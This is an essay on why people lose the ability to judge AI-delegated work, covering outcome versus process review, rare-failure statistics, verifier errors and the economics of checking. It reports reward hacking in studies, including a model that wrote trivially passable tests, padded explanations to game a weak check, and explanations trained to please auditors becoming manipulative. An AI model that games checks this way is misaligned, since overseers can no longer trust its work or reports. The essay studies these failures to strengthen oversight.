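# How people lose the ability to evaluate work done by AI

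## Judging work by its results and judging it by how it was done

AI systems now write software, review research literature, plan deliveries and advise on business decisions. The people who ask for this work seldom redo it to check whether it is right. They look it over, then accept it or send it back. Work handled this way is generally called delegated work. How people make that decision, and what happens once they can no longer make it well, are questions for AI safety researchers, economists, psychologists and software engineers.

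Process evaluation means judging work by examining the work itself and the reasons for each step. Outcome evaluation means judging it by results that people can observe after it is done, such as passed tests, profits or satisfied users. Suppose a small company asks an AI system to write the code for its booking site. To evaluate the process, a reviewer can read the code before it runs and ask the system why it handles payments the way it does. To evaluate the outcome, the reviewer can put the code on a server, watch how much memory it uses, and read what customers write in during the first few hours. An automated test is outcome evaluation even if it runs before launch, because the reviewer learns from a pass only what the code did in certain cases, not why it did it.

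Most reviewers judge work partly by its results and partly by how it was done. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from Ought, the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, places AI systems on a spectrum between these two approaches. It gives most of the credit for the idea to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Its best examples of process evaluation come from outside AI. Engineers and astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it had produced any results, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists can't go back and check when the first stone tools were made, but they trust a date for them because they can reason about the layer of sediment around the tools.

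Process evaluation takes more expertise, though. An engineer can score the layout of a computer chip on power consumption and area without knowing how to design one, but judging the design decisions takes detailed expert knowledge, as *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) points out. Process evaluation can also go wrong, because the reasons an AI system gives for a step may have little to do with how it arrived at the step. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a sceptical essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, raises this objection and a more serious one. If training rewards a system for explanations that its auditors like, the explanations may become subtly manipulative, and plainly false wherever the auditors cannot check them. This worry applies less to software, where reviewers can read the code that will run,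 than to advice to buy a company or change a policy, where reviewers have little to judge except the stated reasons.

### The central claim

The argument that people are losing the ability to evaluate AI work has four steps:

1. People delegate more and more work to AI systems.
2. The work outgrows what those people can follow.
3. Unable to follow the process, they fall back on the results.
4. The results stop separating good work from bad.

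Few people dispute that delegation is growing, but it matters more that it may be hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons: people may have nothing comparably efficient to delegate to instead, and they may not know whether things are going well or badly. The second reason is itself a failure of evaluation, so the problem that the argument starts with may also make delegation harder to reverse.

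The standard example of work that outgrows its judges is a move by the Go program AlphaGo. In 2016, top players took the 37th move of its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol for a blunder, then understood after the game that it was brilliant. Winning is exactly what a Go player wants, so the final score shows whether a baffling move was good. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) warns that most goals are harder to write down. When the score leaves something out, a strategy that nobody understands might be a discovery or a bad strategy that happens to score well, and there is no general reason to think people could tell which.

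In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that people cannot follow. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they do not understand it and permanently give up much of what AI could do for them. AI developers also face pressure to judge by results. Ought concedes that a developer who trains a whole system on final results can almost always beat one who supervises the separate steps, at least on any single metric.

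The first three steps describe how most people already deal with surgeons, airlines and accountants, and this mostly works. A patient who could not follow an operation can still ask how the surgeon's earlier patients did. The case for concern depends on the fourth step, which holds only if AI work contains hidden defects, meaning faults that the checks in use miss but that can cause harm later. There must also be enough of these defects that a buyer can learn little from a good result.

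### Volume, difficulty, delay and selection

A reviewer can reach that point for four reasons. People arguing about AI oversight often confuse them, but they need different remedies.

Volume is a problem when there is more work than people can read. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the user would judge it by how happy they would be after inspecting its work in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every round of training, so they use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. At the company with the web service, the AI system might produce forty changes a day while the reviewer can read only ten, a problem that more reviewers would solve.

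When the difficulty is a lack of expertise, adding reviewers who have the same gap would not help. A reviewer who knows nothing about cryptography will not notice that login code generates its security keys in a predictable way, even after ten careful readings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) examines the training method in which people rate a model's answers, and lists this difficulty as one of the method's fundamental limits. People can give poor ratings when an example is hard to evaluate, even with perfect information and extended time.

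Delay is a problem because harm can appear after the work has been judged. Suppose the booking site records every visit in a log file that the program never clears. The site runs perfectly for seven months, and then the disk fills up. A competent programmer would have caught this by reading the code, which is why delay is an argument for process evaluation. For some tasks the wait is much longer. Ought gives the example of forecasting the long-term consequences of vaccines, which people would like AI to help with, and says that collecting outcome data for such tasks ranges from expensive to impossible.

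Selection is the cause most specific to AI. Developers train a system by rewarding whatever scores well on some check. If work can score well without being good, training can teach the system to produce such work. For example, if developers reward a cleaning robot for leaving no visible dirt, it gets the same reward for pushing the mess under the rug as for removing it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

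Farquhar and colleagues showed that a model can score well on a measure while doing poor work. They had one of Google's Gemini models solve programming problems in two stages. First the model wrote tests, earning reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. Then it wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. The researchers compared its measured score with ground truth, the true quality of the work as established by a better method than the everyday check, in this case a set of good tests they had held back. The model's measured score was high even though its code did poorly on the held-back tests. A second model, trained so that later rewards gave it no incentive to write easy tests, had a lower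 measured score but wrote much better code. Anyone choosing between the two by measured score would have picked the worse model. The researchers designed this setting to produce the problem, so the experiment shows that selecting for a measured score can create such a gap, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* gives a milder example. On a set of school math problems, extra training on final answers lowered the share of wrong answers but raised the rate of errors in the written reasoning. The rise was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the training damaged the reasoning, but the reasoning did not improve along with the answers.

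The usual response to reward hacking is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward. As Farquhar and colleagues observe, this works only if whoever supplies the reward can detect it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes how, after such repairs, new gaming has tended to appear along some dimension that nobody was monitoring. The problem has persisted from one generation of models to the next.

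Two of the four causes, volume and difficulty, lead people to judge work by its results instead of reading it. The other two, delay and selection, make the results a poor guide to the quality of the work. A company with far too much work to read could still be safe, provided its results remained informative.

Scalable oversight is the research problem that covers most of this topic. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where it meant supervising a system properly when it is impractical to thoroughly evaluate everything the system does. Researchers now use it when work is too difficult for people to evaluate, as well as when there is too much of it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the aim as keeping AI systems in line with human intent even when they surpass human expertise.

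### Why checks normally work

Tests, audits and track records have long helped people judge what they were buying, even when they understood little about it. Anyone who expects these methods to fail for AI should explain why.

Checking is usually easier than making. *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, an essay sceptical of stories in which AI escapes human control, relies on this point. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but universities now teach it to undergraduates. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it because they have standard measures of load-bearing. According to the essay, an AI system trained on such measures might exploit their gaps, but standard technical remedies should deal with that. This seems fair for bridges, but it is less reassuring for kinds of work that don't yet have an equivalent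 of a load test.

People who pay for bad work also tend to see it fail. A firm with a poor head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. Much bad AI work is noticed in the same way. If an AI cheats to get code past its tests and the code then does not run, users will complain. This is the best general reason for optimism, and it applies to every fault that shows up soon and affects the buyer.

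A less obvious reason is that nothing steers a human programmer's mistakes away from the lines of code that the tests exercise. The tests therefore catch a reasonable share of the mistakes, and a clean result is some evidence about the untested parts. Audits rest on similar reasoning. An auditor who closely examines a few random cases learns about the rest, as long as the rest resemble them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes using this in training by combining rare, thorough evaluations with frequent, less thorough ones. The thorough evaluations show whether a floor without visible dirt really means a clean office, and they take away the robot's incentive to hide dirt under the rug.

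Track records work when the same person has done many similar jobs and any failures have had time to appear. People trust senior engineers and surgeons largely on this basis, and rarely because they could judge who was right in a technical disagreement between two of them.

Random audits and track records can fail in several ways. A large volume of work does little harm by itself to a random audit, unless the dangerous faults are too rare to turn up in the sample. Difficult work is a more serious problem, because the auditor can't recognise faults in the cases they inspect. When faults take time to appear, a track record looks better than it is. Replacing the worker has the same effect. A surgeon builds up a record over twenty years, while a company that moves to a new model every few months either starts again each time or assumes the old model's record still applies. Selection also breaks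 the assumption about where mistakes fall, because training a model against a check removes the faults the check can detect and leaves the others.

### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether and how often these things go wrong is uneven. Statistical and economic theory can show how much a run of good results proves and when it stops being worthwhile for a firm to pay for checking, but only under assumptions that need testing. Finance has a long record, most of it without AI, of investors who judged by returns and missed the tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. We know they missed it because the losses eventually came. Applying this lesson to AI means arguing by analogy.

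Tests of AI-written code come closest to counting hidden defects, because researchers can run stricter tests on code that has passed the ordinary ones. Experiments on human judges can vary the difficulty while holding the workload fixed, and can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and miss problems it doesn't flag. Studies of skill loss examine whether relying on AI makes checkers worse over time. Records from software teams reflect real workloads and deadlines, but they seldom show which approved changes were faulty.

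Mathematics is a good place to look for counterexamples, since a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if no person has followed it. The most obvious remedy is to use AI to check AI, which researchers have tested in experiments. Its weak point is correlated errors, the mistakes that the producer and the checker share. Scenarios of slow loss of control, such as the one Christiano published in 2021, are arguments, not observations, and are as strong as the evidence for the steps they assume. An organisation can test its own reviewers more directly by planting known faults, called seeded errors, in the work they check and counting how many they find.

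## The statistics of good results that say little about the work

A good result is evidence that work is sound only if unsound work would have been less likely to produce it. If a faulty system and a good one would both probably get through a year without trouble, a year without trouble is weak evidence that the system is good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much such a year should raise confidence in the system.

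Suppose a company runs 1,000 systems built by AI, and 10% of them have a serious defect. Over a year, 95% of the defective systems and 99% of the sound ones run without trouble. That leaves 95 defective and 891 sound systems with a clean record, so a system with a clean record still has a 9.6% chance of being defective. Now suppose an inspector reads each system instead, finds 80% of the defects and raises no false alarms. The inspector passes 20 defective systems and all 900 sound ones, so a system that passes has a 2.2% chance of being defective.

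| Check | Defective systems that pass (of 100) | Sound systems that pass (of 900) | Chance that a passing system is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One clean year | 95 | 891 | 9.6% |
| Inspection | 20 | 900 | 2.2% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, the share of defective systems that pass divided by the share of sound ones that pass. It is 0.96 for the clean year and 0.2 for the inspection. A ratio of 1 would mean that passing gave no information. To get from 10% down to 2.2% by waiting, the company would need about 39 consecutive clean years, even if each year were an independent trial. Failures are more informative. Of the 14 systems that give trouble in the first year, 5 (36%) are defective, but the other 95 defective systems show no problems that year.

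The numbers in this example are invented, and with other numbers a clean record can be strong evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out the ratio for safety tests that send a model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. With 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, the ratio is 0.77 when the worse model answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts and the better one half as often, so a clean result hardly separates them. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the same result cuts the odds of having the worse model by a factor of about 14. People can therefore learn a lot about common faults from clean results, but very little about rare ones.

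### Failures too rare to see

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* uses all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible after *n* successes in a row is conventionally the *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Under the rule of three, then, the failure rate after *n* uses without a failure could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

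Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations may still have a complication rate as high as 3%, though the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such upper limits in later decisions out of caution can make those decisions worse, and recommends using whatever else they know about the risk.

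If an AI system answers 520 test prompts without harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, on average, would still answer all 520 without harm 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

Engineers of aircraft software met an extreme form of this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, testing alone could support the claim that an aircraft meets the requirement only after three billion hours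 without a failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight would run before its first failure. The average is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years of testing with one copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

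Fixing faults as they turn up does not solve this problem, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found and fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system under test. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times, so each improvement took more testing than the last. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

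Littlewood and Strigini also argued that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, a person with no prior knowledge of it should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion trouble-free hours must therefore either watch the program run for a billion hours without failing or start with very good reasons for confidence. In most engineering, those reasons come from process evaluation, which may show that the design is simple, that the theory behind it is well understood, or that it makes only small changes to something people already trust.

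A supplier's record is a weak substitute for evaluating the work. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of falling short.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that one version's mistake does no harm. The calculated failure rate is very low, provided the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Testing can expose shared failures that are this common, but if two versions fail together only once in ten million hours, testers could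 run them for a hundred years and probably never see it happen.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a slow system that testers can run fast. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Cheaper computing has since made this kind of testing more practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back after two decades and say that their basic message still holds, but that simulation now allows far more testing. The results then depend on whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They also object to readers who wrongly credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, and think it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system.

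Little delegated work has to meet aircraft standards, but even modest assurances can take a lot of testing when a system can fail in many ways. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, studied about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. Their method for deciding when to stop testing needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish, at 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

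Testing each step of a long task does not directly bound the risk of the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten trials at each stage. A developer wants to claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The 40 trials support that claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

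Testers can learn more from a small test by recording more than pass or fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) looks at how likely each test query is to produce a bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the much larger number a model will receive in use. This could reveal a danger before anyone has seen the failure. The method relies on the test queries resembling later ones and on the pattern continuing beyond the measured range.

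### Many attempts and one check

An AI system can make a thousand attempts at a task and show its user only the ones that pass a check. Suppose the task is hard and only 20 of the attempts are sound. All 20 pass. The check is a good one, and wrongly passes just 2% of the other 980 attempts. But that is another 20 or so, which means that about half of what the user sees is unsound. On an easier task, with 500 sound attempts, the same check would let through ten bad ones, and only 2% of the passing work would be unsound. (The 2% error rate is an assumption; tests of AI-written code measure the real figure.)

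Making more attempts does not make a solution that passes a check more likely to be correct. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) analysed systems that generate solutions until one passes. More attempts raise the chance that something passes but do not change the check's error rate, so accuracy has a limit however much computing power a developer uses. When they took the harm from wrong solutions into account, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

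Unlike filtering, training changes the model, and a developer who rewards every pass rewards the 20 unsound attempts as much as the 20 sound ones. Suppose that after training, 60 sound attempts and 240 unsound ones pass. The unsound share of passing work has risen from 50% to 80%, even though the increase in the pass rate from 4% to 30% looks like excellent progress.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when this happens in a simplified model of training against a check that never rejects correct work. Training reinforces unsound work that already passes, in proportion to its share of the passes, which always pushes the unsound share up. As the model learns to replace failing answers with correct ones, it may also become more or less likely to pass with unsound work. The unsound share grows whenever these two effects add up to more than zero.

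Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record, however complete it is. The check gives the same result for a wrong answer that passes as for a right one, so the record looks the same whether or not any of the accepted work is wrong. Auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness does help. In their experiment with a language model, training on the check alone raised the measured reward while correctness fell, and a correction based on such audits reversed the trend.

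A check's score can be much higher than the true score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to explain decisions by naming the features behind them, and one weak check tested only whether the named features were sufficient. The model learned to pad its lists, in one case naming eight features when only three determined the decision. By the end of training, the check's score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67.

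A check can also get worse as the model it judges gets better. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checks in training, cites a check that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the model producing them was stronger. The review finds that random errors in a check mostly slow learning down, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can stall training or make it collapse.

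Still, training with weak tests does not always increase the share of wrong programs that pass them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write code, rewarding one group for passing about three tests per task and another for passing about a hundred. The weaker tests did reward wrong programs, but the share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the two groups ended within a quarter of a percentage point of each other on new problems. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so the weaker tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to exploit the tests. Zhang limits the findings to small models, short tasks and short training runs, and I would not rely on the same result for a much more capable model.

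### Decisions that come before the results

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a booking site has a fault that makes its log file fill the disk after seven months. At month three, the site would run perfectly with or without the fault. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the chance of the fault is still 10%.

Meanwhile, the company keeps approving forty changes a day, so it will have approved about 8,400 by the time the first disk fills. If 1% of them have a similarly slow fault, 84 such faults will already be in use. The first result comes too late to stop any of them, though the company can still learn from it what to look for next time.

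Growth makes the record look better. If the volume of AI work doubles every seven months, half of all the work the company has approved is less than seven months old. When the company calculates a failure rate from all of this work, it counts thousands of changes as successes before they have had time to fail.

Changing models also makes old results less relevant. Li and colleagues note that if a failure rate can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, no statistical method can establish when it is low enough, because past trials carry no information about future ones. Switching to a new model is a milder case, since the new model usually has something in common with the old one.

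People can sometimes discover a problem sooner by measuring something that changes before the failure. A graph of free disk space would have shown the problem with the log file within days. But somebody has to think of drawing that graph, which takes some understanding of how the program could fail.

### When results are enough

Outcome evaluation can still be useful. If the defect in the earlier example of 1,000 systems causes one use in 20 to fail, and sound systems never fail, then after 100 uses without a failure, the chance that a system is defective drops from 10% to less than 0.1%. Those 100 uses might take a morning, and they don't require an inspector.

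Planning delivery routes is a task of this kind. A company plans many routes, drivers complain the same day about bad ones, and a bad route wastes only an hour or two. Choosing the wording of an advertisement and deciding how much fresh bread a shop should order are similar. Spam filtering fits only partly, because people see the junk that gets through but may never find out about an invoice that the filter blocked.

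The trials also have to be reasonably independent. A hundred routes planned in the same dry week are almost no evidence of how well the AI plans for snow. Kaur shows that if prompts come in families of 25 variants, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. A clean record on one kind of input also puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind, unless there is some reason to expect the AI to perform similarly on both.

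Finally, a clean record is reassuring only if there is a limit on what a single failure can cost. After 300 clean jobs, the failure rate could still be 1%. If the worst failure costs $50, the expected loss is at most 50 cents a job, and most companies would stop worrying. But the expected loss could be as high as $100,000 a job if the worst failure costs $10 million. Investment funds with a hidden risk of rare, very large losses have surprised their investors in this way.

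Results can be good evidence about one part of a delegated job and weak evidence about another. The owner of the booking site can tell within a day whether the page layout works, by checking whether customers manage to book. The owner can't judge the backups that way, because a backup that doesn't work causes no trouble until someone needs it, but can easily test them by restoring one before anything goes wrong. For the code that protects customers' card details, a year without trouble is weak evidence, so someone competent has to read the code.

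## Economic models of why checking falls behind production

Paying someone competent to read the code makes sense only if reading it costs much less than writing it would have. Many AI researchers expect this to hold for most work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

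The safety researcher Jan Leike applies the same idea to work that people cannot check alone. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he grants that people would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in a large program written by AI. But if a second model points out a possible bug, people can decide whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

### When checking is easier than doing

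In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) accepts that checking can be easier than producing for what he calls bounded checks, which confirm an answer without redoing the work. A student who could never have found an eigenvector of a matrix (a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks) can still check a proposed one by multiplying it by the matrix. The student has no such test for whether a population's growth follows an exponential or a logistic curve, or whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Judging these takes nearly as much competence as doing the work, and sometimes more, because a plausible error can be harder to catch than to avoid. Osano concludes that students should delegate only what they can verify independently.

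Wei's Instagram example includes both kinds of check. A few minutes of using the app will show whether photos load, but not whether strangers can read private messages.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased sample. Computer scientists often study problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, which would make checking easier than solving within that class. But this sample leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

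Critics replied that a buyer doesn't need a method that works for every program. If a contractor delivers a program that might run forever, the buyer can send it back and ask for a proof that it stops, or for a program that obviously does. Websites do something similar when they let users format comments with a few simple symbols instead of HTML, the language of web pages, because harmful HTML is hard to recognise. This remedy works if a simple version of the product is good enough.

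Wentworth answered that checking is hard because it has to rule out every possible fault, especially when someone may be trying to hide one. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. One critic responded that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching problems, and that a correct claim about a security hole is easy to confirm. In a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. Wentworth was not reassured, because people would mostly fail to notice examples that were too hard to recognise.

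An expert who claims to have found a security hole in software can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody can follow the explanation. There is no equivalent demonstration for a flaw in a ten-year business strategy. Even for software, confirming every reported bug does not show that no unreported ones remain.

Wentworth wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that his disagreement with Paul Christiano may come down to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, he thinks, delegation is fundamentally workable. But a task can be easier to check than to do and still be too hard to check. More importantly for the economics, the usual comparison is between a person checking and a person doing. Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and one hour to review. One reviewer can keep up with eight programmers. If an AI system writes the same change in five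 minutes, one reviewer can't keep up with even one copy of it, although reviewing is no harder.

### A fixed amount of review

Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For a team that spends 80% of its time writing code and 20% reviewing it, writing eight times faster makes the whole job only 3.3 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the job would be only five times faster.

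The law applies only if the team still does all the reviewing. A company can avoid the limit by skipping some reviews. Suppose its programmers produce 100 changes a week, and its reviewers can carefully read that many. If AI raises output to 800 changes a week, the reviewers can carefully read only 12.5% of them. They could instead spend an eighth as long on each change, but then none of the reviews would be careful.

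Suppose programmers write 100 changes a week, 5% of the changes are faulty, and a careful review catches 80% of the faults. Reviewers catch four of the five faulty changes, and one gets through. If AI raises output to 800 changes a week with the same fault rate, but reviewers can still check only 100, they catch four of the 40 faulty changes and 36 get through. Output has increased eightfold and the number of undetected faults 36-fold. To keep undetected faults at one a week, the AI would need to make a faulty change only about once in 720, compared with once in 20 for the programmers.

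The company can catch more faults by choosing which changes to review. If half of the faulty changes are among the 100 that look riskiest, reviewing those catches 16 faults instead of four. But the company needs a quick way to recognise risky changes, and 24 faults still get through.

### Two costs that move apart

In the example, the company's reviewing capacity stays the same by assumption. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, try to explain why it might stay low, or even shrink, while AI improves. They give each task two costs:

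- cost to automate = *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))
- cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

*H* measures how complex the task is, *K* is computing power, and *A* and *P* are the stocks of public and private knowledge that an AI system can draw on. In the cost to verify, *w* is the expert's wage, *S* is the expert's experience, and *t* is the time until the true result is known, which can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a bad venture capital investment. Experience reduces the cost because an experienced person can often foresee the result without waiting. Reading time has no separate term because Catalini and colleagues treat the cost mainly as the burden of being answerable for work that may still turn out badly.

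Companies automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage. They can afford to check the work when checking costs less than a budget *B*, the most they are willing to pay for safety. The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks that meet both conditions. Tasks that are cheap enough to automate but cost more than *B* to check fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone.

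In an invented example, all tasks are ranked from easiest to hardest, and the harder ones also take longer to show results. At first AI can cheaply do the easiest 40%, and people can afford to check the easiest 60%, so they can check everything AI does. After computing power doubles, AI can cheaply do 80%, but people can still afford to check only 60%, so a quarter of the AI's work is too expensive to check.

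Experience may also decline, because people gain it by doing routine work. In the simplified version of the model, experience levels off at the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which it fades. If AI takes over entry-level work and nobody pays for practice to replace it, fewer juniors become experts, which Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop. Suppose routine work falls from 50% of people's time to 10%, and experience fades by 10% a year. Experience eventually drops to a fifth of its original level, and each check costs five times as much. A company could easily miss the decline, because it is only about 8% in the first year and takes a decade to reach 50%.

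Experts also speed up automation when they check AI work, because their corrections become training data. This data adds to *P* and lowers the cost of automating the next set of tasks.

### Why a company might deploy work it has not checked

Catalini and colleagues argue that a company often makes more money by using work it knows it can't afford to check than by refusing it, because the company keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

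Suppose a person can do a job safely for $100, and AI can do it for $5. Checking the AI's work costs $150 and catches every failure. Without a check, one job in 1,000 causes $200,000 of harm, or $200 per job on average. The best choice depends on how much of that harm the company pays for:

| Option | Cost per job if the company bears 10% of the harm | Cost per job if it bears all the harm |
|---|---|---|
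| A person does the job | $100 | $100 |
| AI does it, with a check | $155 | $155 |
| AI does it, without a check | $25 | $205 |

A company that bears 10% of the harm will use unchecked AI, even though this is the most expensive option for society. Cheaper checking might not change that. If a check cost $50, checked AI would cost $55 a job and be the best option for a company that bore all the harm, but a company that bore 10% would still save $30 a job by not checking.

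Leaving work unchecked is reasonable when failures are cheap. It becomes a problem when failures are costly and someone else pays for them. The problem would exist even with an unlimited supply of human checkers, as long as they had to be paid. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and insurance, which would raise the budget *B*. They expect companies to keep hiring expert checkers in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where failures already cost money.

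### What the model assumes

The prediction that AI's abilities will outgrow human checking follows almost directly from the two formulas, because computing power appears in the cost to automate but not in the cost to verify. As computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply approaches 100%, while the share people can check stays the same. Catalini and colleagues do not estimate how fast either cost is changing.

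If companies use AI as the checker, the cost to verify also falls as computing power grows, which in theory closes the gap. The model still predicts trouble because it includes a large penalty for correlated errors, but the size of that penalty is an assumption, so the argument depends on what experiments with AI checkers find. According to the paper, better monitoring tools could also reveal results sooner, and realistic simulations could give juniors the practice they no longer get from routine work. If these tools and simulations improve fast enough, the gap need not widen.

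Whether a loss of experience makes checking more expensive depends on how wages are assumed to vary with experience. In the main model the wage is fixed, so less experienced checkers are more expensive per task because they do the job less well. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let wages rise faster than experience. Under their formula, the most experienced people are then the most expensive per check, so a general loss of experience would make checking cheaper. A shortage of experts could push their wages up and restore the original result, but the main model does not cover how wages would respond.

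Catalini and colleagues also acknowledge that some outputs, such as protein structures and mathematical proofs, are easy to check even when the process that produced them is complicated. Checks of these outputs are bounded in Osano's sense. The model is most worrying for work such as corporate strategy, where good quarterly figures can hide a mistake for years.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they bought

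Customers can fail to discipline companies that sell unchecked work. Economists have studied why this happens in markets for credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatment, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

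The seller can exploit this by doing too little, by doing more than the customer needs, or by charging for work that was never done. There is some evidence that sellers do. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite a survey for the US Department of Transportation that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

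Markets can nevertheless keep sellers honest. A garage that makes the same profit on a small repair as on a large one has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers will choose prices with this effect under three conditions:

1. Customers are similar to one another.
2. It is much cheaper to have the same expert diagnose and fix the problem than to go to two experts.
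3. Customers can verify which treatment they received, or the seller is liable if it was inadequate.

The third condition matters most for delegated AI work. A record of an AI agent's actions can show that it ran a security test, just as the old part left in the boot shows that a mechanic replaced it, but the record can't show whether the test was thorough enough. Liability works well for car repairs because a driver soon notices if the car still won't start. If the work has a hidden defect, the buyer may not discover it for years, and by then it may be hard to prove who caused the damage or to recover the cost.

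AI changes the second condition, since a second opinion from another AI system might cost only a few cents. That could help buyers a lot, provided the two systems don't make the same mistakes.

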